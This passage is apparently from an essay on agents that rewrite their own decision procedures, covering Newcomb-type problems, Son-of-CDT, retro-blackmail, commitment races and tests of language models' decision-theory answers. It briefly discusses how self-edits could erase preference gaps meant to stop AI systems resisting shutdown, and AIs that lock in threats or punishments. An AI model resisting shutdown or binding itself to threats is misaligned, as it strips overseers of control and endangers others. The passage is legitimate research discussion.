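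Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, they are a sunk cost, so swapping the album for the egg alone isn't irrational. He may be right about that later choice. But an agent that can edit itself can adopt the rule before the first swap, when the egg and the dollar are still available and it has an ordinary reason to protect them. It could then keep the gaps in its preferences without losing the dollar.

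Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that self-revision will tend to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences instead. In their example, John and David choose a pizza together and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. The pair behaves like a single agent with incomplete preferences. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

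Suppose John and David have mushroom half the time and can swap it for anchovy, and have anchovy the other half and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, an average of 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If each gives up one veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises the averages to 2 and 2.5. They now act on a complete ranking of pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If one kind of offer is more common, they can randomly decide whether to give up each veto, with odds that keep their chance of getting anchovy the same.

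Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David are oddly inconsistent in this story, because they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. The two also have to agree about which offers are likely. An agent that always looked ahead could compare whole plans and see that accepting both swaps is better for both John and David than refusing both. It could also accept only the first swap, for averages of 1 and 3, or only the second, for 2.5 and 1.5. Compared with accepting both, each of these plans is better for one of them and worse for the other, so the agent can avoid the loss without a complete ranking of the plans.

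In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result of this kind. An agent that follows his rule for choosing among plans will never carry out a plan that it ranks below another available one, even under uncertainty. He also denies that choosing a plan fills the gap in the agent's preferences. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and arbitrarily walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. A commenter on the paper replied that the agent still fills the gaps, but does so at the first step.

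Petersen's distinction is sound for an agent that only picks a plan, but it gives less protection to one that edits its preferences. An agent with a gap between hay and water doesn't object to a successor that prefers hay, because that successor will never choose anything the agent considers worse. But the successor would object to an edit that restored the gap, since it might then end up with water. Arbitrary edits can therefore close gaps but are unlikely to reopen them, and over many revisions an agent might lose most of its gaps unless it also wants to keep them. This matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

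### Whether later selves owe earlier ones consistency

Some philosophers don't think losing money over a series of choices is a sign of irrationality. As Pettigrew reports their view, a different self, or time-slice, makes each choice, and a group of selves can lose money without any of them being irrational. Strotz had similarly called a person over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared the problem to a family in which the oldest brother controls the estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over.

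In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy answers the objection for circular preferences. If the academic had to choose among all three contracts at once, they would be dissatisfied with any choice, because they would prefer one of the others. The preferences are therefore defective even at a single moment, and the money pump only reveals the defect. Pettigrew's own test also avoids the objection, because it involves only one choice of decision theory.

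Levy's answer doesn't help with hyperbolic discounting, because the agent's preferences at any one moment form a consistent ranking. It prefers the 100 on day 0 and the 60 on day 10. If the agent on those two days counts as two choosers, the first imposes the day 0 rewrite on the second, which then gets a reward it values at 33 instead of one it values at 60. Strotz asked which date's preferences should have authority over the rest, and thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable. In practice, the first self able to edit the agent decides, whether or not later selves owe it anything.

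Binding can also benefit nearly all the selves. Andreou describes a person whose successive selves all want a comfortable retirement, but each of whom would rather leave the saving to the others. Suppose our hyperbolic agent can give up 1 unit on any day to gain 2.5 units two days later. By today's weights, the 2.5 units from saving today count as 0.833, so saving today is a net loss of 0.167. Saving tomorrow is a net gain of 0.125, and saving the day after is a net gain of 0.167. If at least two more days follow, each day's self would therefore rather have every self save than none. If the agent can rewrite itself on day 0, it will spend that day's unit and build a successor that saves on every day after.

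## Why causal decision theory would replace itself, and what its successor gets wrong

A hyperbolic discounter wants to rewrite itself because its preferences will change. An agent with constant preferences may also want to rewrite itself if others can predict its choices. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with two boxes, a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if she expects two-boxing.

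Causal decision theory, which judges acts by their effects, recommends two-boxing. The agent's choice can't change what is in box B, so the agent uses the same probability *p* that the box is full in valuing both options. One-boxing is then worth *p* million dollars, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) supposes that *p* is 1 per cent, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000.

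Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act that would be the best news, which here is one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B, so the expected value is $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, there is only a 1 per cent chance that box B is full, so the expected value is $11,000.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that function, so her prediction matches the agent's choice for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. A functional agent therefore one-boxes. Unlike an evidential agent, it would also smoke in Casper's lesion example, because whether someone has the lesion doesn't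 depend on a model of their decisions.

Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing, 21 per cent favoured one-boxing and 47 per cent gave some other answer.

### What a causal agent would pay to change

Before the prediction, a causal agent reasons differently because its design will affect what the predictor finds. If it stays as it is, she will probably predict two-boxing, and it can expect $11,000. If it turns itself into a one-boxer, it can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite. An hour after the prediction, it would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the same rewrite.

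The agent doesn't adopt evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine also offering it a binding commitment not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer has spread. The agent would refuse, because the commitment has no effect on whether it has the lesion.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy to show how much the timing matters. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself just before someone copies it. The copy will inherit the change, so the agent makes itself a cooperator and gets 2 instead of 1.

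Now suppose the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself just after the copying. It treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If it gives the copy a probability *p* of cooperating, it values cooperating at 2*p* and defecting at 2*p* + 1. It therefore sees no reason to rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

Nate Soares describes the error behind this in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. A causal agent evaluates an act by imagining that it chooses that act, keeping everything its decision doesn't cause the same, and recalculating its payoff. When it faces a copy of itself, it therefore imagines one of them cooperating while the other defects, which can't happen.

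The agent wants the same outcomes before and after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself determine the best act. An agent also needs a way of imagining what would happen if it acted differently, and a causal agent's way of doing so changes as events pass beyond its influence.

### A successor with a cutoff date

A causal agent that can foresee this will want to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein work out that it would choose a successor that always does what would have had the best effects as judged from the moment of the rewrite. People online call this successor Son-of-CDT. It takes account of predictions that depend on its rewritten code but ignores those that depend only on what came before the rewrite.

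Suppose a causal agent rewrites itself on Monday and will play Newcomb's problem twice on Wednesday. For one game, a predictor examined the agent's code on Sunday, worked out how it would rewrite itself, and filled box B or left it empty accordingly. For the other, a second predictor will examine the new code on Tuesday. Both predictors are right 99 per cent of the time. On Monday the agent assigns some probability *p* to Sunday's box being full, and thinks nothing it does can change that probability.

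| Successor's policy | Value to the agent on Monday | Average winnings of agents that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box in both games | *p* million + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Two-box on Sunday's prediction, one-box on Tuesday's | *p* million + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box in both games | *p* million + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The agent picks the second policy because it seems to be worth $1,000 more than the third. But the Sunday predictor foresees this and usually leaves her box empty. Agents that pick the third policy win $979,000 more on average.

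Whether the successor one-boxes depends on how the predictor got her information, and the date matters only because it affects this. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor will one-box if the predictor examined the successor itself, and two-box if she examined the original agent and inferred from it what the successor would do.

The successor will give any agents it builds the same cutoff. With an earlier cutoff, they would leave $1,000 behind in Sunday's game for what the successor considers no benefit, and with a later one, they would lose money in games like Tuesday's. The successor is therefore reflectively stable, at least among these alternatives, but its cutoff depends on when the original agent happened to get the chance to edit itself. The hyperbolic agent that froze its impatience on day 0 had the same problem.

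In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a causal agent as one that doesn't care about events outside its causal future. As time passes, it stops caring about more and more of the world. Rewriting itself prevents it from losing more of its concerns but doesn't restore those it has already lost.

### Retro-blackmail

Because of the cutoff, anyone who has the original code can exploit the successor. Soares and Fallenstein first describe an ordinary case of blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy AI system from its code has written a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the virus is out, it will stop only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

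Once the virus is out, an agent that follows causal decision theory will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so blackmails the agent. If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it will choose a successor that refuses to pay, and the researcher will not blackmail it.

In the retro-blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher uses the original code to predict how the agent will rewrite itself. If the agent would commit itself to refusing, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

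But a causal agent thinks that its choice can't influence a prediction made from the old code. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the virus will be released. It expects to lose $80 million if its successor would pay and $120 million if its successor would refuse, so it rejects the commitment. If it were certain that the virus was coming, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

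Offering the rewrite earlier doesn't help if the researcher will still work from the original code. Making the agent choose a policy in advance, rather than deciding once the virus is out, doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless causal agent refuses in the ordinary case but still pays in the retro case. To refuse in both, it would have to recognise that the researcher's prediction and its own choice come from the same reasoning. Self-revision can lead a causal agent to choose policies in advance, but the agent sees no benefit in recognising that connection for predictions made from its old code.

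### Does the successor really have this shape?

Some people doubt that a causal agent would choose such an awkward successor. One objection is that a causal paperclip maximiser would get more paperclips from a successor that respects every prediction, whatever its date. In the Wednesday example, the equivalent argument is that the agent should pick the third policy because agents that pick it are richer.

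But a causal agent judges a rewrite by what it will cause, not by comparing itself with other agents, and a rewrite on Monday can't put money into a box that the predictor closed on Sunday. The objection would be correct if the predictor were going to examine the new code and refill the box, but then the game would no longer depend on a prediction made before the rewrite.

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines Alice and Bob, two believers in causal decision theory who have just heard of Newcomb's problem. They decide to commit at once to a good strategy for all such problems. They work out the mathematics and arrive at something much like functional decision theory, without ever doubting causal decision theory. A reply points out that their commitment would cover only predictions made after their conversation. If a predictor had made her prediction earlier, they would still two-box,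 even if she had foreseen the conversation and its result.

If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the agent might also be unsure whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, its choice causes the prediction. Suppose it cares about the money that the original will receive. One-boxing gains a million dollars if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so it should one-box if it thinks there is at least about a one in a thousand chance that it is the copy. A causal agent that reasoned this way could one-box on old predictions without rewriting itself. Carlsmith doesn't think this kind of uncertainty can save causal theory. It doesn't help if the predictor relies on something other than a copy, such as a record of past behaviour, or if each copy cares only about its own money.

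The successor also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. If the agent expected someone to reward agents only for choosing the alphabetically first option, it might adopt that rule. The usual description of Son-of-CDT assumes that other people respond to what the agent chooses, not to how it decides.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that it would have paid after tails.

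Suppose her predictions are always right. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

$$\tfrac12\times10{,}000-\tfrac12\times100=4{,}950,$$

while a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. Once the agent has seen tails, though, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. A causal agent therefore refuses. So does an evential agent, since it already knows that the coin landed tails and paying would only be news of a loss.

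Either agent would give up almost $4,950 beforehand to become an agent that pays. A causal agent has to make the change before the predictor examines it, but an evidential agent can make it later, as long as it hasn't seen how the coin landed. This is because its decision to change would be good evidence that the predictor had predicted payment.

The successor is updateless. It follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so it hands over $100 even when it knows it has lost. How well this works depends on what the agent believed when it rewrote itself.

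The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a less artificial example with the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it promises to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A causal or evidential agent knows that it would have no reason to pay once in the city, so it can't honestly promise to, and she leaves it there. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both kinds of agent would do better if they could bind themselves to pay.

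Evidential agents also have their own reasons to rewrite themselves. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investor that sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the investor perfectly, considers asking it for $100 million. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor won't pay. The researcher explains all this in the request.

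Once the request arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. Before any request, it would see that the expected loss is $100.2 million for an agent that pays and $0.6 million for one that refuses, so it would rewrite itself to refuse. A causal agent would refuse without a rewrite.

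### Does self-replacement show that a theory is wrong?

Soares and Fallenstein trace this kind of criticism to two philosophers. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem. He and Christopher Meacham, writing in 2010, supplied the terms "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending" for a theory that fails when applied to that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Pettigrew, expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, and they object that causal decision theory recommends that agents stop using it as soon as they can.

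The traditional defence of two-boxing, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James Joyce among others, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. In Carlsmith's version, two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000, and they sensibly take the $1,000. One-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they take the smaller sum. They end up richer only because the predictor gave them better options.

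A defender of causal decision theory can add that a large enough reward could make it rational to adopt almost any trait, as when the billionaire pays people not to use a correct theory. In Carlsmith's example, a superintelligence offers you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio. The belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. Similarly, a causal agent's willingness to become a one-boxer doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

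Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two offers differ because the superintelligence pays for a particular belief, as someone might pay agents for using the alphabetical rule. Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes agents will take, whatever they believe and however they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they know of no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

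But they don't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that agent can never avoid it, while other agents might.

Fairness is a good answer to the Paris example, but it doesn't refute two-boxing. A causal theorist can agree that the predictor responds only to choices and still say that, by the time the agent chooses, the money is either there or not. Some causal theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time: it would commit to one-boxing in advance, but would two-box if it had made no commitment.

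Carlsmith argues against causal decision theory without relying on self-modification. He imagines two copies of a deterministic program that receive exactly the same inputs in separate rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. The two are certain to make the same choice, so each will get either a million or a thousand. No one is rewarding irrationality. A causal agent still takes the thousand. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake, and that the argument for sending the million is as good after the copying as before it.

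Yudkowsky and Soares offer another example, in which the causal agent's choice conflicts with its own beliefs. Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. For one dollar, the agent can buy a coin that Death can't predict and use it to choose a city, which would give it a 50 per cent chance of survival. The agent believes it is certain to die without the coin. But when it evaluates each city, it holds Death's location fixed, so at least one city always seems to offer a 50 per cent chance of survival or better. It therefore keeps the dollar.

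I find these examples more persuasive than the argument from self-replacement. An agent's wish to replace its decision rule is good evidence that the rule won't last, but weaker evidence that the rule is wrong. The successor's stability doesn't show that it is right, either. A causal theorist would say the successor is correct to two-box on Sunday's prediction, and so has no flaw left to correct. By the standard of functional decision theory, it has kept half of the original flaw and will never correct it.

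Functional decision theory also has problems. An agent that follows it leaves the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million, which most people find strange. The theory also requires the agent to imagine that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one, which is like imagining that 2 + 2 is 5. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

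### How language models answer

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, the most systematic test of how language models reason about these problems. It has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent faces copies of itself or accurate predictions of its behaviour, and each question has a correct answer. According to the research group Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly. Another 130 questions have no agreed answer and measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing.

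Models that understand decision theory better have also tended to favour evidential theory, though understanding a theory doesn't mean agreeing with it. A 2024 dataset linked greater ability with one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same pattern when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, with more capable models having more favourable attitudes to evidential theory.

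Informal tests give similar results. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 blog post, found that o4-mini, GPT-4o and the other models it tried would one-box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) put the problem to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all of them chose one box. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a separate probability puzzle.) Six of the seven also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six would smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional theory better than the simplest form of evidential theory. But the test used only a few prompts per model, and people who write about decision theory online often favour one-boxing, so the models may be repeating a familiar answer.

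The 2026 post also asked what the models would do if the million became $1,001. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. The post suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle, but a consistent evidential or functional agent might switch too. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value is now about $991 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95 per cent. Grok 4 did this calculation, got the same figures as DeepSeek, and still chose one box. Neither post varied whether the predictor had examined the model itself or an earlier version, which would separate a functional agent from Son-of-CDT.

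Kundu and colleagues studied choices in a game instead of stated opinions. They gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten samples at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every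 level.

Many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The score above which cooperating is better then depends on what the other player would do otherwise. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's example, that threshold is 50 per cent if the other player would otherwise defect, and 75 per cent if they would otherwise do the opposite of what you do. Most of these models assumed the other player would otherwise defect.

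The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. When Kundu and colleagues had another model label the reasons, concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases.

Some of the cooperation depended less on evidence about the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise and so couldn't help predict what the other player would do.

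## Commitments made too early and impossible to undo

A causal agent wants to rewrite itself as early as it can, because its new code can influence only the predictions that others make after the rewrite. If several agents can bind themselves like this, they may race to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this race can push agents to commit before they have thought enough, sometimes with disastrous results for all of them.

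His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. If the first driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the second driver sees it, he can get −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so he swerves. She gets the best result in the table because she gave up the option to swerve.

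Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they will give in to any threat they believe, unless they expect giving in to invite many more threats.

Thinking longer can leave such an agent worse off. It loses if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes first in time. The second driver would have done better not to look. But an agent can also learn of a commitment by reasoning about what the other is likely to do. If the first driver knows that the second will predict her move and then respond as well as he can, she can safely throw out her wheel. He therefore has a reason to commit before he tries to predict anything. Kokotajlo points out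 that agents would be better off collectively if they learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner.

Suppose both drivers can throw out their steering wheels at the start, and each thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the other will do so too. Throwing out the wheel has an expected payoff of −0.4. Keeping it yields −1 if the other driver commits and, say, −0.5 if neither does, for an average of −0.52. So both drivers throw out their wheels, and each gets −10.

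*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AI systems could make commitments too early and be unable to undo them. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs.) Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either has had time to verify what the other has done, so their demands add up to 120 per cent.

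### Two ideas of fairness

Agents can also ruin each other when they only mean to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while, then edit themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, they are stuck in an all-out war when they meet many years later.

Suppose two agents can reach any pair of utilities in the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0). If they don't agree, both get 0. Game theorists have used plausible principles to derive several rules for choosing a fair outcome, including these two.

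- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains. Along the edge from (1/2, 1) to (1, 0), the second agent gets 2 − 2*x* when the first gets *x*, so the product is *x*(2 − 2*x*). This is largest when *x* is 1/2, and no other point in the region does better, so the solution is (1/2, 1).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could possibly get. Here each could get at most 1, so they should get equal amounts. Setting *x* equal to 2 − 2*x* gives (2/3, 2/3).

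If the first agent has committed itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, the first insists on 2/3 and the second on 1. But the second agent can get at most 2/3 if the first gets 2/3, and the first can get at most 1/2 if the second gets 1. They can't reach an agreement, and each considers the other a bully.

If they had adopted the opposite rules, the first would have insisted on 1/2 and the second on 2/3, and they could have met both demands with some left over. Agents that choose their rules before they know whom they will meet can't tell which of these situations they will be in.

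### Regret without a remedy

The agents in earlier sections mostly keep their flaws because they approve of them. But an agent in a commitment trap can't undo a choice that looked best at the time and has since turned out badly. For example, a driver who threw out her steering wheel may realise before the crash that this was a mistake.

Like someone with a fear of flying, the driver who threw away her steering wheel is stuck with a flaw she would like to remove. But she gave up the ability to fix it herself, and her commitment depended on that. If she had kept a spare wheel, the other driver would have had no reason to swerve.

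Derek Parfit described a similar trap in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. One day the first man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, even though it was irrational to ignore that one.

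Whether the agent will regret its commitment depends on what it has changed. If it has only bound its actions, for instance by giving a subordinate program instructions it can't revoke, it can still recognise the mistake. If it has also rewritten its values so that it wants to carry out its threats, its successor may approve of the commitment even as it leads to disaster, and the commitment would then be a flaw only by the original agent's standards.

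People can rarely bind themselves this thoroughly. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything. An AI might only need to change its code to bind itself. Kokotajlo also suspects some AIs will be less afraid to make threats because they will be harder to retaliate against than people. He isn't certain, though, that commitment races will be a serious problem.

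### Why being updateless is not a way out

Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, argues that an updateless agent can fall into the same trap, even though it already follows the policy that its prior rated best and so might seem to have no need to race to commit. His reason is that the agent depends on what it believed early on.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates the danger with an example. Alice is playing Chicken against a driver who can predict her policy perfectly, and she sees his move before she makes hers. With the payoffs above, if her policy is always to go straight, he will swerve and she will get 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever he goes straight, he will go straight and she will get −1. But some drivers are "crazy" and go straight whatever she does. If the probability of meeting one is *p*, always going straight has an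 expected payoff of −10*p*, so it is the better policy when *p* is below 10 per cent.

Suppose Alice's prior puts *p* at 5 per cent. If she is updateless, she will go straight even when she sees the other driver coming straight at her, because her policy already took that possibility into account. If she meets another updateless agent with the same prior, both will go straight whatever the other does, just as a crazy driver would, and they will crash.

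Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent can learn anything without fearing information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the problem remains because the agent still has to decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. If its actions depend on what others do, it can avoid some crashes, but others can exploit it. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

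Yudkowsky also thinks sensible agents can make early commitments pointless. Suppose one player demands a share of $10, and the other can agree or leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree to a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns just under $5 on average, so nobody gains by committing to it first.

This could greatly reduce the damage in the bargaining example. The second agent thinks the first deserves 1/2, so it would accept the demand for 2/3 with a probability just below 3/4. Each would then get almost 1/2 on average instead of nothing.

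But this policy discourages only agents that expect it. DiGiovanni points out that another agent may have committed to a threat because it expected a softer opponent, and will now carry it out anyway. An agent could also pressure Yudkowsky to change his idea of fairness by punishing others whose idea differs from its own. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he can't derive his policy from first principles.

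He and Soto also disagree about how much greater intelligence would help. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also to get a larger share. Soto thinks most superintelligences probably won't be able to coordinate easily from the start.

### Paying for the same coin every week

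An early prior can also cause trouble when nobody is making threats. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays a predictor $100 after losing a coin toss because a policy of paying would have earned it $10,000 if it had won. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) imagines that the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the agent had won, the predictor would have paid it $10,000 for each week in which she predicted it would have paid her after losing.

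Each week of paying has an expected value of $4,950 when judged before the coin toss, so the updateless agent pays forever. After two years it has lost $10,400 and will never get anything back. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week. They may feel even worse if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the other result was never possible.

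The agent sees no mistake, since repeating the bet doesn't change the odds. Demski's more serious objection is that an updateless agent may never adapt to the world it lives in. Suppose its prior gives equal chances to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards will pay it $20,000 if its policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Under this prior, the expected value of paying on Earth is $2,475, and that of refusing is $10,000. So the agent refuses, no matter how long it has lived on Earth or how sure it is that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but such a prior is likely to include many worlds like Lizard World.

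One remedy is to make the agent reason from beliefs that are updated after a delay. If the delay is a year, the agent will pay for the same toss for about a year and then stop, but it will still pay for a new one. One objection is that this agent would want to make itself fully updateless. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that a fully updateless agent would leave itself alone, and that one with a broad prior might edit itself because it knows too little. The theorems he and his colleagues proved in 2025 do show that such an agent would do something like leave itself alone, but only under the restrictive assumptions described earlier.

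Demski's best argument concerns an AI that is supposed to act on human beliefs. Suppose its designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the AI could work out which is right. If it always gives each candidate equal weight anyway, the result might be catastrophic by human standards. The designers would therefore want it to learn which prior to use. People who want to become updateless are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should have.

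### New possibilities and new ideas of wisdom

Alice's prior might also leave out crazy drivers because she has never thought of them. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its original policy after discovering such a possibility. A closed-minded Alice sees a driver coming straight at her, realises he might be crazy, and goes straight anyway.

An open-minded updateless agent instead asks what prior it should have had if it had known about the new possibility from the start, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. Unlike in ordinary learning, Alice doesn't treat the other driver's behaviour as evidence that he is crazy. She only asks how common crazy drivers should have seemed before the game. If the answer is 20 per cent, going straight is worth −2 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

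A normal driver can take advantage of this. If he knows that going straight will make Alice think of crazy drivers, he will go straight, and she will swerve and get −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow that policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

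However, an agent that can revise itself might choose to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons. Staying open-minded might take too much computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents might respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict.

An agent can also be open to new possibilities but unable to adopt new ways of reasoning. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" in terms of its current hypotheses, its principles for choosing a prior, and its view of what kinds of things exist. Later it stops fully endorsing Bayesian reasoning and no longer thinks in terms of priors. But its definition of wisdom still requires a prior, so it has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

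DiGiovanni calls ideas "wisdom concepts" if they help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake but nobody can objectively verify them. They include standards for good philosophy, rational belief and rational choice. He doubts that people can leave all of these to future AIs, because the first AIs people rely on will need suitable attitudes from the start, and those attitudes will shape those AIs' successors.

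### Giving commitments time to take effect

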